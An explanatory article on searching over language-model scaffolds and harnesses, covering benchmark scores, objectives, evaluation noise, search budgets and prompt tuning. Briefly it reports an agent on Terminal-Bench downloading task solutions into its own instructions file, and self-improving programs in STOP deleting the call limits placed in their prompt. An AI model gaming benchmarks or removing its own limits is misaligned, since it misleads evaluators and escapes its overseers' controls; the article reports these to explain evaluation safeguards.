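# Meta-optimisation of language model scaffolds: designing prompting and scaffolding procedures by search over a distribution of tasks

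## What is a scaffold, and why can its design be optimised?

A scaffold is a program that calls a language model, supplies its context and tools, and uses its outputs. In a coding assistant, for example, the scaffold chooses which files go into the prompt, runs the commands that the model writes, sends back the error messages and decides when to stop. Meta-optimisation of scaffolds is the search for the scaffold that does best on average over a population of tasks. The search changes only the scaffold and keeps the weights of the model inside it, called the target model, fixed. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) posed the problem in this general form. By 2026 most work on it was called harness optimisation, the term used in *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models can do the optimising.

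### From a single call to an agent loop

After training, a language model is a fixed set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input text into probabilities for the next piece of text. A sampler draws one piece, appends it to the input, and repeats until the output is complete. The draws are random, so the same input can give different outputs. Zelikman and colleagues therefore treat the model as a randomised black box $L: \Sigma^* \to \Sigma^*$, where $\Sigma^*$ is the set of all finite strings. Nothing persists from one call to the next, and the model on its own can't open a file or look anything up. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes bare language models as stateless response generators.

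The simplest scaffold pastes the task into a template, sends it to the model in one call, and returns the reply. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats this as the degenerate case of an agent. Chain-of-thought prompting also uses a single call, but the prompt asks for step-by-step working before the answer. This can help because each piece of output becomes input for the next, so the model can use intermediate results in later steps. Training has since replaced some of this prompting. Qi and colleagues note that reinforcement learning trained DeepSeek-R1 to write long chains of reasoning on its own.

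A majority vote, also known as self-consistency, sends the model the same question several times and returns the most common answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time, independently on each call. A vote over three calls is right 65% of the time, and a vote over five is right 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same votes lower accuracy to 35% and 32%. So whether voting helps depends on the model and the tasks, and the same is true of most of the designs that follow.

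In a draft-and-revise scaffold, one call writes an answer, a second step produces feedback, and another call uses the feedback to revise the answer. The feedback may come from the model or from an outside source, such as a failing unit test. Outside feedback is usually more useful because it contains information the model did not have. In Tree of Thoughts, the best-known tree-search scaffold, the model proposes several next steps from a partial solution, the scaffold scores them (often with more model calls), and the search expands the promising ones and abandons the rest. A search three levels deep that keeps five partial solutions at each level and tries five continuations of each makes 5 + 25 + 25 = 55 proposals, and has to score all of them, to produce one answer.

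An agent loop lets the model decide more of the control flow. At each step, the scaffold assembles a context from the task, the latest observation and anything stored in memory. The model replies with a final answer or an action, such as a shell command or a web search. The scaffold executes the action, records the result and repeats the process until the model stops or the budget runs out. ReAct is an early example, and commercial examples include the coding assistants Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex CLI from OpenAI. Long runs produce more text than fits in the model's input, so the design must specify what the scaffold summarises, what it drops and what it can retrieve later.

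Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, found that more elaborate scaffolds did not consistently score higher. They collected published scores on SWE-bench, where each task is a real issue from an open-source Python project. With GPT-4o, the agent loop of SWE-agent resolved 23.2% of the issues, while Agentless, a fixed pipeline that locates the fault, repairs it and validates the repair, resolved 38.8%. With Claude Opus 4.5, a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of Python scored 76.8%, compared with 77.6% for a full software-engineering environment.

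The vocabulary is unsettled. "Workflow" tends to suggest steps in a fixed order and "agentic system" a model that chooses its own steps, but authors use both loosely. "Harness" spread in early 2026 with the slogan "agent = model + harness", which *Harness Engineering* (2026) credits to a series of posts from the software company LangChain. Some authors keep "scaffold" for what exists before the model runs, such as the system prompt and the tool definitions, and "harness" for the machinery that runs it. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), the two do not stay apart in practice, because the running system keeps rebuilding the prompt and the tool list. *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification* (2026) draws the distinction and then bundles both into every candidate, since its optimiser could edit both. For the purpose of optimisation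 they are one object, and "scaffold" covers it. (In an older sense that *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) records, a harness is a suite for testing models, which is something else.)

### Ten scaffolds around one model

The clearest sign that the choice of scaffold matters comes from comparing scaffolds around the same model. TerminalBench-2 (also written Terminal-Bench 2.0) has 89 tasks in a computer terminal, each with its own environment, a human-written solution and tests that decide success (*Terminal-Bench*, 2026). In March 2026, *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) listed scores on this benchmark for ten scaffolds around Claude Opus 4.6. Nine scores came from the public leaderboard, and the tenth was for a scaffold that the paper's own automated search had written.

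| Scaffold around Claude Opus 4.6 | Tasks passed (%) |
|---|---|
| ForgeCode | 81.8 |
| Meta-Harness | 76.4 |
| Capy | 75.3 |
| Terminus-KIRA | 74.7 |
| MAYA-V2 | 72.1 |
| TongAgents | 71.9 |
| Droid | 69.9 |
| Mux | 66.5 |
| Terminus 2 | 62.9 |
| Claude Code | 58.0 |

The spread is 23.8 points, but the scores at both ends are doubtful. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce ForgeCode's 81.8% from its public code. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* reports that ForgeCode's agent had in several cases downloaded a solution from the internet and put it into its own instructions file. The benchmark's maintainers rescored those trials to zero but did not name the model involved. In late April 2026, Codesota's *ForgeCode / Claude Opus 4.6* page listed the pair at 79.8%. The Meta-Harness score is doubtful because the search ran on the same 89 tasks as the final evaluation. Claude Code's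 score, at the bottom, was partly due to problems in the benchmark. When Terminal-Bench (2026) released repairs to 28 of the tasks in May, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points, the largest gain among the pairs it showed. Without ForgeCode, Meta-Harness and Claude Code, the other seven scaffolds still range from 62.9% to 75.3%.

Speed explains part of the remaining gap between scaffolds. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared Codex CLI with Terminus 2, the benchmark's plain reference scaffold, on the repaired tasks. With GPT-5.4, Codex led by about 20 points under the standard time limits, but most of that lead disappeared when the limits were extended up to 32-fold. With GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. A faster scaffold helps anyone with a deadline, but speed is different from the ability to solve harder problems. The gaps are also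 smaller on the repaired Terminal-Bench leaderboard, which lists six models in both Terminus 2 and their developers' own scaffolds. Each model's two scores differ by 0.4 to 8.1 points, and each score has a margin of error of two to three points.

The choice of model appears to affect scores more than the choice of scaffold does. Guo and colleagues found 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds on the original benchmark, and the median gap between a model's best and worst score was 13.6 points. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, fitted a statistical model to 143 runs from the same leaderboard and attributed 88% of the variance in ability to the language model, 8% to the scaffold and 4% to the particular pairing. These findings are compatible because the 55 language models in Bulut's analysis range from weak to very strong, so differences between them account for most of the variance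 even though scaffolds have a sizeable effect. On a task that an average agent solves half the time, Bulut's estimates imply that a scaffold one standard deviation better would raise the chance of success to about 62%, and a model one standard deviation better would raise it to about 82%. Both sets of data are observational, as teams choose their own model and scaffold and tune them together.

The best scaffold also depends on the model. *When Agents Fail* (2026) ran four models in four scaffolds on all 89 tasks, and the leading scaffold changed with the model. With MiniMax, OpenCode's average over four runs was 18.0 points higher than DeepAgents', but DeepAgents had the highest average with DeepSeek.

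### Design as an optimisation problem

For a fixed language model, a distribution of tasks and a way to score results, every possible scaffold has an expected score, and some score higher than others. Zelikman and colleagues observe that in this setting "designing a scaffolding program is itself an optimization problem". Engineers had already been working on this problem by hand, reading failed runs, adjusting a prompt or a retry rule, and trying again. But a scaffold is source code, which language models can write, so a model can propose the next scaffold and a program can score it.

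Standard optimisation methods are poorly suited to this problem. There is no useful gradient to follow between programs, and a one-line edit can change a scaffold's behaviour completely or not at all. Scores are noisy because the model's outputs are random. Scoring also takes a lot of computation, since each scaffold must be run on many tasks, with perhaps dozens of model calls in each. A typical search by Lee and colleagues scored only about 60 candidates.

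Older fields have worked on versions of the same idea. In *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, Rice (1975) asked how to choose the best algorithm for a given problem instance. COSEAL's *Algorithm Selection* page gives the modern version, which is to find a mapping from instances to algorithms that optimises expected performance over a distribution of instances. Automated algorithm configuration tunes the settings of a single algorithm for a class of problems. *From Performance to Understanding* (2025) credits tools such as ParamILS, SMAC and irace with establishing it as black-box optimisation, where the optimiser receives only settings and scores. Auto-WEKA and Auto-sklearn extended this to whole machine-learning pipelines, and *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this lineage back to Rice. Neural architecture search looks for a neural network's structure instead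 of its weights, and meta-learning, or learning to learn, trains a learning procedure on many tasks so that it does well on new ones. Scaffold search differs from most of these because it can search over any program, and its proposer can read the code it is changing and the record of how that code failed.

### Data splits and repeated attempts

A search can test scaffolds on only a sample of tasks from the distribution, so the highest measured score tends to overestimate that scaffold's true success rate. Suppose sixty scaffolds all have a true success rate of 50% and each runs once on 89 tasks. The standard error of each measured score is $\sqrt{0.25/89}$, or 5.3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the sixty scores will average about 12 points above the true rate, near 62%, even though the scaffolds are equally good.

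The remedy is to divide the tasks. The search set supplies the scores and failure records that guide new proposals. Scores on a validation set, which the proposer does not learn from, determine which candidates to keep. The test set is used once, at the end, to measure the chosen scaffold. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) uses this three-way split, and its optimiser never receives outcomes or traces from the test tasks. Many searches use fewer sets. *HarnessFlow* (2026) uses a single validation set both to guide refinement and to pick the winner, so the winning score on that set is biased upwards in the way just described. In their mathematics experiment, Lee and colleagues searched on 250 problems and tested on 200 others. They did not split TerminalBench-2, arguing that 89 expensive tasks were too few to divide, and instead looked for signs of overfitting, such as task-specific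 strings in the scaffold's code.

Randomness raises a second question of measurement: how many attempts does a scaffold get? Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. The usual estimator, which Buchanan and colleagues take from a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and colleagues, makes $n \ge k$ attempts at a task, counts the $c$ successes, and computes

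$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain a success. With two successes in five attempts, pass@1 is 0.4, pass@2 is 0.7 and pass@4 is already 1.

The difference is large on real benchmarks. In *When Agents Fail*, GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI solved 76.4% of the TerminalBench-2 tasks at least once in four runs, but only 60.4% in an average run. Pass@k counts a task as solved even though the system may be unable to tell which attempt succeeded, so it describes what a user gets only if something can check the attempts and pick out a good one. A scaffold can try to do this, but if it makes $k$ independent attempts and submits one of them unchanged, its own pass@1 cannot exceed the pass@k of those attempts.

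## What exactly is being maximised?

To compare scaffolds, a search needs a single number for each one. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, use the expected score of a model $M$ running inside a scaffold $H$. With $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of tasks, it is

$$J(M,H) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{M,H}(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(\tau, x)\,],$$

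and the problem is to find the $H$ that makes $J$ largest while $M$ stays fixed. Here $x$ is one task drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$, and $\tau$ is the trace of one run on it. The same model and scaffold can produce many different traces on the same task, and $\pi_{M,H}(\cdot \mid x)$ gives the probability of each. The utility $r(\tau,x)$ scores the run. If it is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $J$ is simply pass@1 over the whole distribution.

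Nobody can compute $J$ exactly, because it averages over every task that might turn up. A search uses the average over its search set $D$, a sample of $n$ tasks:

$$\hat J(M,H) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in D} r(\tau_x, x).$$

Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, for example, search on 50 examples in each domain and keep another 50 for the final test. The estimate can be off because the sample happened to contain easy tasks, or because the runs happened to go well. Write $p_x$ for the scaffold's chance of solving task $x$, and suppose it makes $R$ independent runs on each task. The variance of the estimate is then

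$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_x)}{n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_x(1-p_x)]}{nR}.$$

Extra runs on the same tasks shrink only the second term, so they can't make up for a small sample of tasks. To save money, *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) runs each candidate on a subset of the validation tasks and uses the results to estimate its score on the full set, which is itself only an estimate of $J$.

Most scaffold searches hold the model $M$ fixed, often because it belongs to someone else. *WHALE* (2026) instead treats the model's weights as a second variable, and alternates between training the weights with the scaffold fixed and searching for a scaffold with the weights fixed.

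### A worked example

Suppose every question has two possible answers. On type A questions the model is right with probability 0.6, and on type B with probability 0.4, the same two rates as in the earlier voting example. A vote of five is right when at least three calls are, which has probability

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}p^j(1-p)^{5-j},$$

or 0.683 for type A and 0.317 for type B. The table compares three scaffolds on two task distributions, one with 80% type A questions and one with 20%.

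| Scaffold | Accuracy, 80% type A | Calls per question | Accuracy, 20% type A | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 56.0% | 1 | 44.0% | 1 |
| Vote of five on every question | 61.0% | 5 | 39.0% | 5 |
| Vote of five on type A, one call on type B | 62.6% | 4.2 | 45.7% | 1.8 |

Voting raises the score by 8.3 points on type A questions and lowers it by 8.3 points on type B, so it helps overall only if more than half the questions are type A. An engineer who tested voting on the first distribution and deployed it on the second would have made the product worse.

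The selective scaffold does best on both distributions, but it has to recognise each question's type. Each misidentified question loses 8.3 points. If the scaffold misidentifies 20% of the questions of each type, it is no more accurate than blanket voting on the first distribution, though it still makes fewer calls. If recognising the type also takes a model call, the average rises to 5.2 calls per question on the first distribution and 2.8 on the second.

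A scaffold that recognises type B does better still. With only two possible answers, it can take the vote of five on type B and return the losing answer, which is right 68.3% of the time. This scaffold scores 68.3% on either distribution. The best scaffold therefore depends on which programs are in the search space.

It also depends on the model. If the same three scaffolds use a model that is right with probability 0.55 on type B, blanket voting raises accuracy on the second distribution from 56.0% to 61.1%, whereas with the earlier model it lowered accuracy by five points.

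The two-type setup comes from Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*. They found that on several question sets GPT-3.5's accuracy first rose and then fell as the number of votes grew, and explained this by the mixture of easy and hard questions. Suppose the model is right with probability 0.8 on 70% of the questions and 0.4 on the rest. One call scores 68.0%, a vote of nine scores 76.6%, and beyond that accuracy sinks slowly towards 70%, because the easy questions have little left to gain and the hard ones are still getting worse. If a share $\alpha$ of questions is easy, with success probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the easy and hard ones, the best number of votes is approximately

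$$K^* = 2\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{2p_A-1}{1-2p_B}\right)\Big/\ln\!\left(\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{p_A(1-p_A)}\right),$$

which here is 9.6. The formula applies when $p_A + p_B > 1$ and voting helps at first.

Real questions divide in this way. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B to grade coding work against rubrics. The model was right more than half the time on 80.2% of the rubrics and wrong more than half the time on the other 19.8%. In the second group, a single call was right 10.5% of the time, and a vote of five calls was right only 4.4% of the time.

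Telling the groups apart in advance is much harder than the example makes it look. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) ran two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. A vote over 64 sampled answers lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, yet average accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Using the answer key to choose the best number of votes for each question would have given 48.6% and 44.0%, although these figures are somewhat inflated because the same samples were used to choose the number and to score it. Bahuguna also tried deciding when to vote using two signals that take little compute, which were how far the first few answers agreed and how uncertain the model was about each piece of text. With either signal, accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of what voting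 on every question achieved.

### Dependence on the model and the tasks

Full agent scaffolds show a similar but less tidy pattern. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in each of four scaffolds on three benchmarks, along with two pairings of a vendor's model with its own scaffold. For four of the five models, the best scaffold changed from one benchmark to another. The fifth, Kimi, did best in the openJiuwen scaffold on all three, by 5.6 to 11.1 points. Li and colleagues attribute much of this to how a scaffold reports failures back to the model. Kimi often writes malformed tool calls and needs them returned in a form it can repair, while GPT did best in a lean scaffold.

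*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) is a partial counterexample. It ran three models under three scaffold settings on 36 AI research and development tasks, and the models ranked in the same order under every setting. The best score from three attempts varied by at most 0.035 between settings. But models can keep the same ranking and still have different best scaffolds. Kimi's average score was 0.055 higher with its native scaffold than with Claude Code, and a model's best setting could differ between task categories.

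If the best scaffold varies from task to task, a search might look for one per task. Write $\rho(H,x)$ for the expected score of $H$ on task $x$. Then

$$\max_H \mathbb{E}_x[\rho(H,x)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x[\max_H \rho(H,x)],$$

where the left side is the best single scaffold and the right side lets the scaffold change with the task. If the only choices are one call and a vote of five, the two sides are 61.0% and 62.6% on the first distribution. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Turbo Harness*, go after this gap by training a model of 9 billion parameters to read each task and patch an already optimised scaffold before the run. On 50 held-out software issues they report a rise from 50.7% to 64.0% with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target model. The base scaffold, the editor and the patching step together make up one larger program, so the result is still a single $H$ with a single $J$. It does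 better than a uniform scaffold for the same reason as the selective voter, and it too depends on reading the task correctly.

### Improvers and meta-utility

Zelikman and colleagues state the problem in a more general form, in which each task has its own scoring function. A utility is a pair $u = (u_{\text{func}}, u_{\text{str}})$. The function $u_{\text{func}}$ takes any text string and returns a bounded number, possibly with randomness. The string $u_{\text{str}}$ describes that function for the language model to read, and may be its source code. A task is a pair $(u, s)$, where $s$ is a starting solution.

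One task is to learn parity with noise. The solution $s$ is a short Python function. To score it, the utility generates ten-bit strings, labels each by whether a hidden subset of its bits has an odd sum, and flips about 5% of the training labels. The score is the share of new strings that the function labels correctly. A function that takes more than a tenth of a second on a test scores zero.

An improver $I$ is a program that takes a task and uses the language model $L$ to return a better solution, $s' = I(u, s, L)$. Its quality is its expected utility over the distribution of tasks,

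$$\bar u(I) = \mathbb{E}_{(u,s)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[u(I(u,s,L))\big],$$

and its meta-utility is the average over a sample $D$ of those tasks:

$$\hat u(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u(I(u,s,L)).$$

These correspond to $J$ and $\hat J$, with the improver as the scaffold and $L$ as the fixed model. The main difference is that an improver can call the utility while it runs. The simplest improver prompts the model for several new solutions, scores them all and returns the best. A scaffold on an ordinary benchmark usually can't do this, because the scorer runs only after the scaffold submits its answer. In the voting example, access to the scorer would make the problem trivial, since the scaffold could try one answer and switch to the other if the first scored zero.

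Zelikman and colleagues also define a maximiser, which receives a utility but no starting solution and returns a solution. They show that an improver can be converted into a maximiser and vice versa, but they kept the improver form because a starting solution helped in practice. In their formal analysis, a program that crashes or exceeds its time limit has utility zero, so every string of text has a score, even if it isn't a valid program.

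An improver is itself a string of code, so $\hat u$ is a utility like any other. An improver can therefore take its own source code as the solution to improve, which is the basis of STOP's recursive algorithm.

The description of $\hat u$ given to the model states that the score is an average over a set of tasks but deliberately omits the tasks, so it describes $\bar u$, the quantity of real interest, equally well. A model that could read the sampled tasks might write an improver full of tricks for them, which would raise $\hat u$ but not $\bar u$. The drawback of omitting the tasks is that the model can't see why an improver failed. Lee and colleagues instead let their proposer read the complete traces from the search set, arguing that scores alone give too little information about which part of a scaffold went wrong.

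### Constraints on the search

Maximising $J$ without restrictions would allow some unhelpful solutions, such as swapping in a stronger model or editing the tests, so *HarnessOpt-Bench* adds explicit constraints. Each problem provides a seed scaffold $H_0$ and fixes a triple $\theta = (\mathcal{M}, E, V)$. $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of models a candidate may call, $E$ is the environment of each task, including whether it has web access, and $V$ is the verifier that turns a finished run into a score between 0 and 1. The optimiser may rewrite almost anything in the scaffold's code, as long as the program can still be run in the same way.

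There is also a budget. Each evaluation request $j$ has a cost vector $c_j$, with one entry for each resource, such as requests, task runs or tokens. If $\mathcal{E}_\theta(H)$ is the expected score of $H$ on the held-out test tasks, the problem becomes

$$\max_{H}\;\big[\mathcal{E}_\theta(H) - \mathcal{E}_\theta(H_0)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j c_j \le B,$$

where the limit $B$ applies to each resource separately. Subtracting the seed's score doesn't change which scaffold is best. It does show how much the search added, and dividing by $1 - \mathcal{E}_\theta(H_0)$ gives the share of the possible improvement that the search achieved. By this measure, the rise from 56.0% to 61.0% in the voting example is a normalised gain of 0.11.

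The last element is a disclosure policy, which sets what information the optimiser gets from each evaluation. Under the benchmark's three-way split, described earlier, the optimiser has access to the inputs, individual results and traces on the development tasks (the search set), but only to the average score on the validation tasks. This is a compromise between STOP, which hides the tasks from the optimiser, and the approach of Lee and colleagues, which gives it access to the traces.

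In the benchmark, an optimiser may make up to 100 evaluation requests on each of the development and validation sets, and may run up to four times the number of tasks in each set. The target model's tokens are also capped, but the optimiser's own reasoning is not. These limits are enforced outside the code that the optimiser can edit. Every model call passes through a gateway that counts tokens, and the optimiser's sandbox contains no test data. This matters because an optimiser may remove limits that it can edit. Zelikman and colleagues had first written the call limits into the prompt of the starting improver, and later versions of the improver deleted them.

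Other papers count the budget differently, which makes their results hard to compare. *HarnessFlow* limits the number of refinement attempts, so each attempt counts the same however much compute it uses. *Task-CoEvolve* limits the number of task runs, which rewards testing each candidate on fewer tasks.

### Accuracy against cost

Limiting the compute used for the search doesn't limit the compute used by the resulting scaffold. In one *HarnessOpt-Bench* run on document questions, the last four candidates made three, four, five and six parallel attempts at each question. If the objective is accuracy alone, a slightly more accurate scaffold ranks higher no matter how many extra calls it makes.

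One remedy is to treat accuracy and cost as separate objectives. A scaffold dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on one. The Pareto frontier is the set of scaffolds that no other scaffold in the comparison dominates. In the voting table, if recognising the type requires no extra calls, selective voting dominates blanket voting on the first distribution because it achieves higher accuracy with fewer calls. A single call and selective voting are both on the frontier, and the choice between them depends on how much extra accuracy would justify the additional calls.

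Lee and colleagues give a real example, a text classifier built on GPT-OSS-120B, and compare designs by accuracy and by the number of extra tokens in the prompt. Showing the model every available example gave 40.8% accuracy with 12,300 tokens. A hand-designed memory system called ACE gave 40.9% with 50,800 tokens, and that 0.1-point lead kept it on the frontier of existing designs. The scaffold from their search reached 48.6% with 11,400 tokens, so it dominated both. Designs that used fewer tokens stayed on the frontier, including one that showed the model eight examples and scored 34.3% with 2,000 tokens.

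Frontiers often contain only a few of the systems compared. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) plotted accuracy against dollar cost for models on nine agent benchmarks. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier, and the most expensive model was on it for only one benchmark.

The alternative is to set a price and maximise one weighted score. Mukherjee and Tanjim use

$$R(H) = \text{accuracy} + \lambda_s\,\text{safety} - \lambda_t\,\text{tokens},$$

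with $\lambda_s = 1$ and $\lambda_t$ set so that saving 1,000 tokens is worth one percentage point of accuracy. Half of their safety score rewards refusing unsafe requests and half rewards helping with harmless ones, so a scaffold that refuses everything scores only 0.5. On the safety tasks their search reached 0.781, against 0.569 for a search on accuracy alone. Those scores come from a language model acting as judge on small test sets, but the direction is unsurprising, since the accuracy-only search had no reason to look for safe behaviour.

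A weighted score is convenient because it always produces a winner, but it can miss parts of the frontier. Suppose that recognising the question type takes one call. On the first distribution, a single call then scores 56.0%, blanket voting scores 61.0% with 5 calls, and selective voting scores 62.6% with 5.2. All three are on the frontier, but blanket voting never has the highest weighted score, whatever the penalty per call. Selective voting wins if the penalty is below about 1.6 points of accuracy, and a single call wins if it is above that. A search on the weighted score would therefore discard blanket voting, even though someone with a hard limit of five calls per question would want it.

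### Why the maximum is hard to find

Scaffold search has no gradient, meaning no calculation that shows which small change would raise the score. There is no program halfway between a majority vote and a tree search, and even a numerical setting such as the number of votes can only take whole values. With a commercial model, the weights are also private, so nobody outside the company can calculate how a slight change to the prompt would affect the output.

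Small random edits are a poor way to improve a scaffold. One improver that GPT-4 wrote for Zelikman and colleagues swapped round brackets for square ones and kept whatever scored better, but all of its edits either broke the program or made no real difference. Useful changes tend to be larger and to have delayed effects. Lee and colleagues point out that a change in what a scaffold stores may alter the model's behaviour only many steps later, which makes it hard to judge an edit by its immediate result.

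Noise makes comparisons between candidates unreliable, even when the search has found a good one. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) ran one unchanged scaffold ten times on the same 20 puzzle games, and the scores had a standard deviation of 4.0 points. The run in the original experiment had scored 53.6, 5.0 points above the average of the ten. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured less noise, typically 1.5 points between full benchmark runs. Even so, it takes about 9 runs of each agent to reliably detect a true difference of two points, and about 36 to detect a difference of one point.

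Comparing search methods is even harder, because each run of the same method may produce a different scaffold. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) collected the margins reported in nine papers and found a median of 3.4 points. Detecting a true gap of that size would take 5 complete searches per method on SpreadsheetBench and 23 on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

In the voting example, blanket voting is truly five points better than a single call on the first distribution. But on a search set of 50 questions with one run each, the standard error of the difference is nearly ten points, and the single call would match or beat the vote about a third of the time. Detecting the difference reliably (with 80% power at the 5% level) would take about 1,500 questions. Testing 60 candidates to that standard would take 90,000 runs.

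A search with a fixed budget must therefore trade off the number of candidates it scores against the precision of each score. *HarnessOpt-Bench* concludes that an optimiser can try many candidates with little analysis of each when evaluation takes few resources, but must use earlier failures to choose which change to test next when evaluation is resource-intensive and noisy.

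## How does this differ from ordinary prompt tuning?

Prompt tuning is scaffold search with most of the scaffold held fixed. An engineer writes the program, which sets the number and order of model calls and the tools they can use. The optimiser searches only for the text that goes into those calls. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan et al., 2024) treats each prompt as a template with slots for an instruction and worked examples. A candidate fills every slot with text, and the goal is to find the candidate with the highest average score.

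Split a scaffold $H$ into its prompts $\Pi$ and everything else $C$, which covers control flow, tools and memory. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, make a similar split, and their optimiser changes only the prompts. If the engineer's program is $C_0$, then

$$\max_{\Pi} J(M,(C_0,\Pi)) \;\le\; \max_{C,\,\Pi} J(M,(C,\Pi)).$$

Scaffold search covers a larger space that includes every candidate available to prompt tuning, so its best scaffold can't be worse than the best tuned prompt. A search with a limited budget may still fail to find that scaffold.

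In the voting example, suppose we tune the prompt of a fixed program that makes one call per question. Better wording might raise the model's chance of being right above 0.6, but it cannot turn the program into a vote over five independent calls. A prompt could ask for five answers in a single reply, but each answer would depend on the earlier ones, so the errors would not be independent and the voting formula would not apply.

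Failures are also easier to trace when the program is short and fixed. With a single call, a changed instruction affects the next output. In a pipeline, a poor search query in the first call may surface only as a wrong answer three calls later, and in an agent loop the delay can be even longer. The score doesn't show which prompt caused the error, a problem Opsahl-Ong and colleagues call the credit assignment challenge.

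Longer chains of cause and effect require more feedback. Lee and colleagues estimated that, in the largest setting in each paper, one evaluation produces about 2,000 tokens of text for the prompt optimiser OPRO, 8,000 for GEPA and 15,000 for TextGrad, compared with up to 10 million for their own scaffold search.

### Four levels of search

Prompts and scaffolds are the middle two of four things that a search can improve.

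| Level | What the search changes | What one evaluation involves | What remains for reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | The solution to one task | Scoring that solution | Nothing beyond the task |
| Prompt | Text inside a fixed program | Running the program on a batch of tasks | Text for that program |
| Scaffold | The program, including its prompts | Running the new program on a batch of tasks | A program |
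| Search procedure | The program that proposes and selects scaffolds | Running whole searches | A way to find scaffolds for new tasks |

In *TextGrad*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) use the same software for the first two levels. At the level of answers, GPT-4o repeatedly criticised and revised its code for hard LeetCode programming problems. It solved 36% of them, compared with 23% in a single attempt and 31% with Reflexion, an earlier self-revision method. The code written for one problem does not help with the next. At the level of prompts, they looked for one instruction that would help on many questions.

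Zelikman and colleagues distinguish their system, STOP, from earlier prompt optimisers, which they describe as scaffolds built to write prompts rather than better scaffolds. At the top level, STOP applies an improver to its own code, while Promptbreeder and *metaTextGrad* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues) tune the prompt optimiser itself.

Each level up tends to require more runs. A search that tests 60 scaffolds on 50 tasks each takes 3,000 runs. Comparing ten search procedures takes 30,000, even if each is used for only one such search.

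### Tuning instructions and examples

The early methods tuned a single prompt. In APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer, 2022), a language model writes candidate instructions and the search keeps the one that scores best. OPRO (2023) also gives the model earlier instructions and their scores, then adds each new instruction it writes to that list. Neither method applies directly to a program with several steps, because usually only the final answer has a score, not the intermediate calls.

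*DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) is a framework for writing such multi-step programs. The engineer declares what each call takes in and returns, for example "question -> answer", and connects the calls with ordinary Python code. A compiler then fills in the prompts. It mainly does this by running the program on training questions, keeping the runs whose final answers score well, and using the inputs and outputs of each step in those runs as worked examples in the prompts. A training set of only questions and final answers can therefore supply examples of good search queries without anyone having to write them. Some of the examples may be poor, since a run can reach the right answer despite a bad step.

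With GPT-3.5, Khattab and colleagues raised accuracy from 33% to 82% on mathematical word problems and from 32% to 46% on questions that need facts from several documents. Some of the gain came from people combining the modules into more elaborate programs by hand, rather than from prompt tuning.

MIPRO, the optimiser of Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, tunes instructions and examples together. It first collects several sets of examples for each step in the way just described. A proposer model then writes several instructions for each step, after reading a summary of the data, a summary of the program and some successful examples. MIPRO then has to choose one instruction and one set of examples for each step. With ten of each and two steps, there are already 10,000 combinations, too many to try, so it fits a statistical model that predicts a combination's score from the ones tested so far. It tests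 promising combinations on small random batches and periodically runs the best of them on the full training set. The weakness is that the instructions and examples are fixed before this search begins, so MIPRO cannot use the results to improve them.

MIPROv2 is the version that later papers use for comparison, and *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes it as the same kind of joint search.

In tests with Llama-3-8B on seven tasks, tuning both instructions and examples gave the best result on five. Tuning the examples usually accounted for most of the improvement. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that each need two Wikipedia articles, the untuned program scored 36.1%. The best method that tuned only instructions reached 39.3%, the best that tuned only examples reached 46.2%, and MIPRO, which tunes both, reached 46.4%. Tuning only instructions worked better than tuning only examples when Opsahl-Ong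 and colleagues made the required answer format depend on whether the answer was a person, a date or a place. Tuning only examples then gave 10.4%, tuning only instructions gave 14.6%, and tuning both gave 23.3%. A few examples can't cover every case of a conditional rule that an instruction can state directly.

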